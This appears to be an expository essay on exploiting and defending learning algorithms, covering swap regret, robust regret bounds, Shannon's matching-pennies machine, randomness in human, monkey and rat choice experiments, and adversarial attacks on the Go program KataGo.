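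Suppose the learner always takes the action with the best total so far, and the opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 50, Right 0 and Middle −5,000. Right overtakes Left after about 50 rounds of Bottom. Middle gains 1 per round, so it doesn't catch up with Right until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 4,950 rounds, and the opponent earns about 9,900, an average of nearly 1 per round over all 10,000 rounds.

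The learner earns about 0 in total, and no single action played for the whole game would have earned more than 0, so its regret is about 0. But if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned about 4,950 more. *Swap regret* measures this kind of loss by allowing a different replacement for each action.

If the learner has low swap regret, the opponent's average payoff per round can exceed the Stackelberg value by only a negligible amount in the long run. To see why, we group the rounds by the learner's action. In each large group, that action must be nearly a best reply to the opponent's average behaviour there. If the opponent had committed to that behaviour, the learner could have made the same reply, so the opponent's average payoff in the group can't noticeably exceed the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) concludes that the opponent's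 best long-run strategy against such a learner is to play the Stackelberg commitment in every round.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The learner must have at least three actions in that game, because with two, low regret already implies low swap regret, as Deng and colleagues show.

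Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that a method by Blum and Mansour converts any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. A learner can therefore have the protection of low swap regret without knowing its opponent or the game in advance, but it still can't prevent the opponent from gaining by committing to a strategy first.

With several learners, the opponent may get less than the Stackelberg value, as in a game with two low-regret learners in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022). The learners' joint behaviour may be a correlated equilibrium, in which their choices depend on each other, rather than a Nash equilibrium. The opponent can still guarantee a lower value that accounts for this correlation.

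### Why zero-sum games are different

In a zero-sum game, ordinary low regret is enough, because the learner's average payoff is nearly as high as that of the best fixed reply to the opponent's average behaviour, and that reply earns at least the value of the game. This is why exponential weights could limit any evader in matching pennies to winning little more than half the rounds. The price-changing seller and the opponent in the table above gain more because their games aren't zero-sum.

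*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) examines how much of the remaining margin an opponent can collect. An opponent that knows the algorithm can get at least the game's value in each round, and its total over all rounds can exceed the sum of those values by at most the learner's regret. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that a simple strategy comes within that regret of the best possible total. In each round, the opponent works out the learner's current probabilities and plays a best reply. An evader in matching pennies does this when it emits the bit the learner is less likely to predict.

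An opponent can gain more than the game's value in two ways. It can gain an amount of order 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the learner is still abandoning bad actions. It can also gain an amount of order ηT from the learner's slow response to changes in play. The regret bound for exponential weights, (ln N)/η + ηT/8, has the same two parts, so changing η to reduce one gain increases the other.

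In games that aren't zero-sum, finding the best strategy against a known learner can be very hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible. Their result covers every deterministic mean-based learner whose rate of adjustment meets a technical condition, and extends one that Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved for exponential weights. The proof converts a graph into a game in which any sufficiently profitable sequence identifies a large set of vertices with no edges between them.

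This gives mean-based learners little protection. The number of actions in the hard games grows with the number of rounds, whereas the game in the table has only six cells, and a simple plan works in it. The theorem also concerns near-optimal exploitation, and an opponent may settle for less.

### Planning for the worst case

A learner can also aim for the result it could have guaranteed, given what is true of its environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops this approach for environments that no available model describes completely. For example, a robot may be able to predict how objects move but not how people will react to it.

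In their theory, a model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, instead of a single distribution. The environment may use any distribution in the set in each round, and its choice may depend on the agent's past actions. Each action has a lowest expected reward that the model allows, and the highest of these is the model's *maximin value*. The agent's regret over T rounds is T times this value, minus the agent's expected total reward.

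More than one model may be true of the same environment. Suppose that in matching pennies the agent can guess 0, guess 1 or flip a private coin. A model that allows any evader has a maximin value of 1/2, because the coin guarantees that much. A model in which the evader always emits 0 has a maximin value of 1. Both models are true of an evader that always emits 0, so an agent with low regret on both must win nearly every round against it. If the evader instead emits the opposite bit whenever the agent guesses 0 or 1, only the first model is true, and the agent needs to win about half the rounds.

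The agent has to learn which models are true. Appel and Kosoy do this with a prediction market, an idea they take partly from Garrabrant and colleagues. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts are inconsistent with it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overstate the reward. The market sets its forecasts to hold the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep profiting. With a million models, the total error relative to any true model, in squared Hellinger distance, is at most about 19 with 99% probability, however long the game lasts.

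The agent then chooses actions that either earn close to the maximin value or help distinguish the remaining models. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how much reward the agent must risk when the models differ from its forecast by only ε. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, regret against a finite class grows roughly as √T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below T^α for any fixed α < 1.

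They apply the theory to tasks with S states and A actions, divided into T episodes of H steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

H√(S³AT).

The previous bound grew as T^(2/3). The new one grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states, so it is better only in long enough runs. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, and ignoring constants, the new bound becomes informative only after about 3 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T in this setting.

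The maximin benchmark avoids the impossibility result for policy regret because it is a weaker standard. If the agent knows only that any loss is possible, its maximin reward is 0, so an opponent that punishes its first action forever causes no regret. The benchmark can also be too low if the agent plans only one round ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees 0.3 and cooperating only 0.1, so an agent that considers each round separately may settle for 0.3. Suppose instead that the agent plans 100 rounds at a time and one of its models is that the opponent plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move. Under that model, cooperating throughout guarantees a total of at least 69.4, even if the opponent starts by defecting, so an agent with low regret must average at least about 0.69 per round against such an opponent.

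## How close real opponents come to the worst case

In most of these theorems, the evader knows the learner's rule or can at least compute the probabilities of its next guess. Real opponents rarely know that much. They usually search a record of past moves for a limited range of patterns, so a learner can be quite predictable and still not lose.

### Players that compete for memory

In Hibbard's software experiments, a predictor and an evader use lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. A table might record which bit the opponent usually plays after each pattern of recent moves, so a larger table can distinguish longer patterns. The players normally start with tables of the same size. A player's table grows when it wins a round and shrinks when it loses one. Another setting lets the players' total memory grow, to imitate games in which one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss.

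One player usually ended up with all the memory, unless random moves were frequent. Hibbard doesn't report the table sizes, the settings or the number of runs, so we can't tell how large the winner's advantage was or how quickly it grew.

A simple model shows why random moves would help a player that has fallen behind. Suppose the players share 100 units of memory, each round moves one unit to the winner, and the player with more memory wins 60% of the rounds. A player that has lost all its memory needs about 10 billion rounds on average to get back to 50 units. If coin flips decide 95% of the rounds and the stronger player still wins 60% of the rest, it wins only 50.5% overall, and the weaker player recovers in about 3,700 rounds on average.

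The players in Hibbard's experiments see only each other's past moves and are far weaker than the simulating players in his theorem. They also start out equal, so the experiments test a different claim from the theorem. The results show that a lead tends to grow when winning brings more memory, but they don't measure how often a player that starts with more memory wins.

### From lookup tables to inequality in society

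Hibbard suggests the arms race as one reasonable explanation for the growth of income inequality since the start of the information economy, because economic competition includes variants of the prediction game. He expects inequality to increase further as information systems become more intelligent. He worries that AI will give control to a small group of people, not that it will take control away from humans.

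Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that once technology can create greater-than-human intelligence, it will be difficult to stop inequality of wealth from turning into inequality of intelligence. Wealthy people would then buy better prediction and use it to become wealthier.

The experiments give this argument little support. In them, an advantage leads to further advantage only because Hibbard wrote that feedback into the rules. He offers no income data to show that the same feedback operates in an economy, or that it is strong enough to matter beside other causes of inequality. Also, many transactions benefit both sides, and a trader who keeps losing to a better-informed rival can often stop trading with them.

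Hibbard's explanation for growing inequality is still plausible for some markets. Braverman and colleagues showed that a seller who knows how a buyer learns can take nearly everything the buyer would have gained. If Hibbard is right, inequality should have grown most where firms profit mainly by predicting other people's decisions, which economists could check.

### Two relay machines from the 1950s

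David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both of Bell Laboratories, each built a machine that played matching pennies against people. The machines stored their data in relays, which are electrically operated switches. Hagelbarger called his a "sequence extrapolating robot", or SEER. According to the abstract of his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, a machine that could adjust to a changing environment might be useful to the telephone industry, which has to serve many people with changing needs. Shannon described his machine, a simplified version of Hagelbarger's, in a 1953 memo titled "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine".

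Shannon remarks in the memo's opening, quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, that the machine's way of playing is closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to von Neumann's. Von Neumann's solution is to flip a coin, while a character in Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" wins by working out what his opponent is thinking.

*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of both machines. Shannon's machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the player won or lost the round before last, whether they then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they won or lost the last round. For each situation, it stores what the player did next the last two times that situation occurred. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts they will do it again. Otherwise, it guesses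 at random.

For example, suppose a player has just won, repeated the choice and won again. If the player switched after this pattern the last two times it occurred, the machine predicts another switch. If the player switched only one of those times, the machine guesses at random.

Two bits for each of eight situations make 16 bits of memory. SEER uses the same kind of situations, but from the machine's point of view, and stores about 40 bits. For each situation, it keeps a counter from −3 to +3 that tracks whether it should have repeated or changed its own choice, and a record of how many of the last two occasions it won. If it won both times, it follows the counter. If it won once, it follows the counter with probability 3/4, and if it lost both times, it plays at random.

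Hagelbarger wrote that he and Shannon connected their machines through an umpire machine and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's won by about 55 to 45, although it used about half as many relays. Breazu and colleagues repeated the contest in software, with ten games of 200 rounds. Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, led three of the games after 50 rounds, but Shannon's won all ten and took 1,128 of the 2,000 rounds. Two equal players would almost never produce a gap that large. With machines this small, strategy design mattered more than memory size.

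Breazu and colleagues also wrote a predictor that keeps the whole record of the game. It looks for earlier stretches that match the most recent rounds and predicts that the opponent will make the same move that followed them. This is a form of Prediction by Partial Matching, the compression method that Leshem's combined predictor includes. The predictor won 56% of the rounds against SEER and 57% against Shannon's machine.

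An opponent that knew the rule of Shannon's machine could do much better. Whenever the machine's two stored entries for the current situation agree, its prediction is certain, so the opponent does the opposite and wins. The entries then differ, and the machine guesses at random the next time this situation occurs. The opponent can use that round to repeat its last behaviour, which makes the entries agree again. It therefore wins every second visit to each situation for certain and half of the others, or 75% of the rounds in the long run. No strategy does better, because after each certain win the opponent needs another round to make the entries agree again. The best opponent that Breazu and colleagues tried gained 7 percentage points over chance, out of a possible 25.

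Popular accounts suggest that people did worse than chance against Shannon's machine. The South China Morning Post, in a review of a book by William Poundstone, reports that the machine "beat all comers", and Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) reports that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat it. Neither gives scores. Shannon knew the rule, so his success fits the calculation above, but following the best strategy would require a player to keep track of 16 stored entries. Breazu and colleagues write that their predictor usually beat people too, but they left out the results because they had too few games.

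### How randomly people play

People who lose to a 16-bit machine can't be playing at random, but they may play more randomly when an opponent gives them a reason to. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu tested this in 1992. According to *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, they concluded that people come closer to the equilibrium mixture in games where random play is the best strategy, even without being told to play randomly. Their players faced other people, who probably kept changing how they tried to exploit each other, so no fixed strategy would have kept winning. A human opponent knows only the past moves they can remember and has to guess the rule behind them.

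*Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* also reports an experiment in which people played rock, paper, scissors against opponents they couldn't exploit. As a group, the players chose roughly at random, apart from a small preference for rock. Few individuals followed the expected pattern of repeating a choice after a win and changing it after a loss or a draw, but about as few showed no bias at all.

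Averages over a group can hide patterns that an opponent could use. If half the players always repeated their choice after a loss and the other half always changed it, the group would look random after losses, but each player would be easy to beat. An evader faces one player at a time, so evidence that a group plays randomly doesn't show that its members are hard to beat.

Circumstances also affect how predictable people are. *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load* finds that people are more likely to change their choice after a loss when they have more to keep in mind. It also cites earlier work by Vickery and colleagues in which people came close to playing randomly against rational opponents.

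*Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports a different response to losing, in which people relied less on what they had learned about the opponent and chose more randomly. Those who did this most were less successful against both simulated and human opponents. Random play would have protected them against a strong opponent, but it kept them from exploiting an opponent's weaknesses.

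None of these opponents comes close to the evader in the theorems, but a program that models how people reason can come somewhat closer. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes such a program for Shannon's game. Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. For example, one player might repeat a winning choice, while another expects this and plays against it. The program updates its model of the player throughout the game, but it still has to infer the player's rule from past moves.

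### Monkeys against programs that look for patterns

Experiments with animals allow much longer games, and researchers know exactly what the opponent can detect. In *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game* (2004), Lee, Conroy and colleagues trained monkeys to play against a computer by choosing targets with their eyes. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) reanalyses matching-pennies data from three rhesus monkeys, which played about 268,000 rounds against two programs that tried to predict their choices. A monkey earned a reward when its choice matched the computer's.

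One program used only the monkey's choices, testing whether the monkey favoured one side overall or after any pattern in its last one to four choices. If the program found a statistically significant bias, it exploited the largest one. Otherwise it chose at random. The other program ran the same tests and also looked for patterns that combined choices with rewards.

Against the program that analyzed only their choices, all three monkeys relied more and more on what had happened in the previous round, especially whether they had received a reward. Harré measures this reliance in bits. A choice between two targets contains at most one bit, and for one monkey the previous round eventually provided nearly all of it, so someone who saw that round could have predicted almost every choice the monkey made.

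This program couldn't use that pattern. Suppose a monkey repeats its choice after a reward and changes it otherwise, which amounts to copying the computer's last choice. If the computer has been choosing at random, the monkey's choices also look random to anyone who ignores the rewards. The program finds no bias, keeps choosing at random, and lets the monkey win half the rounds. (Harré finds no clear evidence that the monkeys used this particular rule, but other rules based on the last reward could escape detection in the same way.)

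When the program also took rewards into account, the monkeys gradually relied less on the previous round. Their choices, like those of the people in Rapoport and Budescu's games, became harder to predict once the opponent could exploit the pattern, but were still not random. Seo and Lee (2008), in *Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games*, conclude that a simple reinforcement-learning rule that favours recently rewarded actions accounts well for the monkeys' departures from optimal play.

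Even the stronger program was much milder than a worst-case evader. It considered only the last four rounds, responded only to statistically significant biases, and adjusted its odds to the size of the bias. Suppose a monkey chooses left 80% of the time after some pattern. The monkey wins 32% of those rounds if the program chooses right 80% of the time, but only 20% against an evader that always chooses right.

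The Yale Daily News reported a later experiment in which the computer exploited the way the monkeys learned from rewards and punishments. The monkeys still won more over time by departing from these simple reactions and countering the computer's strategy. An opponent that relies on a fixed model of how the other player learns can itself become predictable.

### Rats that stop using what they have learned

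An animal that can't outguess its opponent can choose at random so that its opponent can't outguess it either. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, tested whether rats do this. In each round, a computer predicted whether the rat would choose the left or right port, and the rat received a reward only if the prediction was wrong. Random choices would earn a reward in 50% of rounds on average against any predictor.

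The researchers used three predictors, each with its own group of 12 or 13 rats. The "cautious" predictor looked at choices and rewards over up to three rounds and reacted only to large biases. The "sensitive" one did the same but reacted to any bias. The "boosting" one used a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into a strong prediction. (These names are only for convenience; Tervo and colleagues number them 1 to 3.)

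Tervo and colleagues also compared the predictors by replaying the choices of one group of rats against a predictor that the group had never faced.

| Predictor the rats faced | Reward rate in play | Replayed against sensitive | Replayed against boosting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 41.6% | 34.4% | 30.6% |
| Sensitive | 43.0% | not applicable | 35.4% |

When the rats' choices were replayed against a stronger predictor, they earned less, so the rats were leaving patterns that a weaker predictor missed. But a replay holds the choices fixed, much as ordinary regret holds the evader's bits fixed, so it ignores how the rats would have reacted. In real play, first-session reward rates were similar against all three predictors, because rats that faced a stronger one left fewer patterns.

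Some rats eventually earned rewards in up to 60% of rounds against the cautious predictor, a rate that random play would almost never achieve. They had learned enough about the predictor to exploit it. Against the boosting predictor, the average reward rate settled at about 48%.

A rate near 50% could mean that the rats were choosing randomly or using a strategy too complicated for the predictor. To distinguish these explanations, Tervo and colleagues secretly changed the game. The computer now rewarded every left-left-right sequence, and otherwise rewarded unpredictable choices only occasionally. A rat that repeated the sequence could earn a reward in 33% of rounds, compared with about 16% for random play.

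Rats that had played against the sensitive predictor discovered the rewarded sequence and reached 23.8% by the third session, about as much as rats with more than 15 sessions of training. Rats that had played against the boosting predictor averaged only 14.5%, although they had a chance to learn the sequence, since they produced it about as often as the other group in the first session.

Rats using a strategy that responds to rewards might also have missed the sequence because they were considering too many others. Tervo and colleagues simulated a family of deterministic learners that remembered up to six rounds, with a wide range of settings. None of them did well against the boosting predictor and badly on the hidden sequence, as the rats had, unless the simulation withheld the rewards for that sequence. This is good evidence against learners of that kind, although it can't exclude every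 deterministic strategy.

Silencing part of the rats' brains gave further evidence that trying to outguess the sensitive predictor lowered their reward rate. The anterior cingulate cortex seems to help animals model their surroundings. When the researchers temporarily silenced it, rats facing this predictor chose more randomly, and their reward rate rose from 44.5% to 47.6%. Silencing it had no detectable effect on rats facing the boosting predictor, presumably because they had already stopped using the region for their choices.

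The switch seems to depend on noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that reaches the region from a small area in the brainstem. When Tervo and colleagues reduced its release there in rats that had faced the boosting predictor, the rats learned the hidden sequence and reached 22.2% by the third session. When they increased its release in rats that had faced the sensitive predictor, the rats failed to learn the sequence and reached only 12.7%. Each group had five rats.

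Tervo and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove that a choice is truly random. The two-percentage-point shortfall from 50% could come from a slight preference for one side, since a rat that chose one port 52% of the time would win 48% of the rounds against an opponent that always predicted that port. It could also come from an imperfect pseudo-random process in the brain. The boosting predictor used only the rat's past behaviour in the session, so a stronger opponent might find patterns that it missed.

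The rats' random play protected them against the predictor but, as theory predicts, also kept them from noticing an easy way to earn more. A learner designed to minimize regret would have kept some weight on the rule "repeat left-left-right" and increased it as the rewards came in. Tervo and colleagues compare the rats' state to learned helplessness, in which repeated failure leads an animal to stop trying, even once its actions could make a difference.

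### Programs trained to beat one fixed program

Unlike monkeys and rats, a trained program that no longer learns cannot change its behaviour when an opponent finds a weakness. An opponent that can play against such a program without limit is much closer to the evader in the diagonal construction.

In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published an attack of this kind on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. While choosing its moves, the adversary could also query KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. It learned to win nearly every game, and its training used far less computation than KataGo's.

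The adversary did not play Go well in general. Its most successful strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around another group. KataGo overestimated how safe the ring was and didn't defend it in time to prevent the adversary from capturing it. A skilled human player learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help. An opponent can therefore beat a program without simulating it during the game if earlier access to the program has revealed a mistake it keeps making.

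Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo in 2024: training on positions from the attack, training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the resulting programs resisted the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy.

This resembles Hibbard's sequence of players, in which each new predictor has an evader that beats it. But the diagonal construction doesn't imply that every Go program must have such a weakness. Go is finite, and unlike in matching pennies, the players take turns and see the whole board. Each side therefore has a deterministic strategy that guarantees the best result possible against perfect play, and an opponent who knew that strategy still couldn't force a worse result. The repeated failures show how far these training methods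 were from finding such a strategy, even in programs that beat the best human players.
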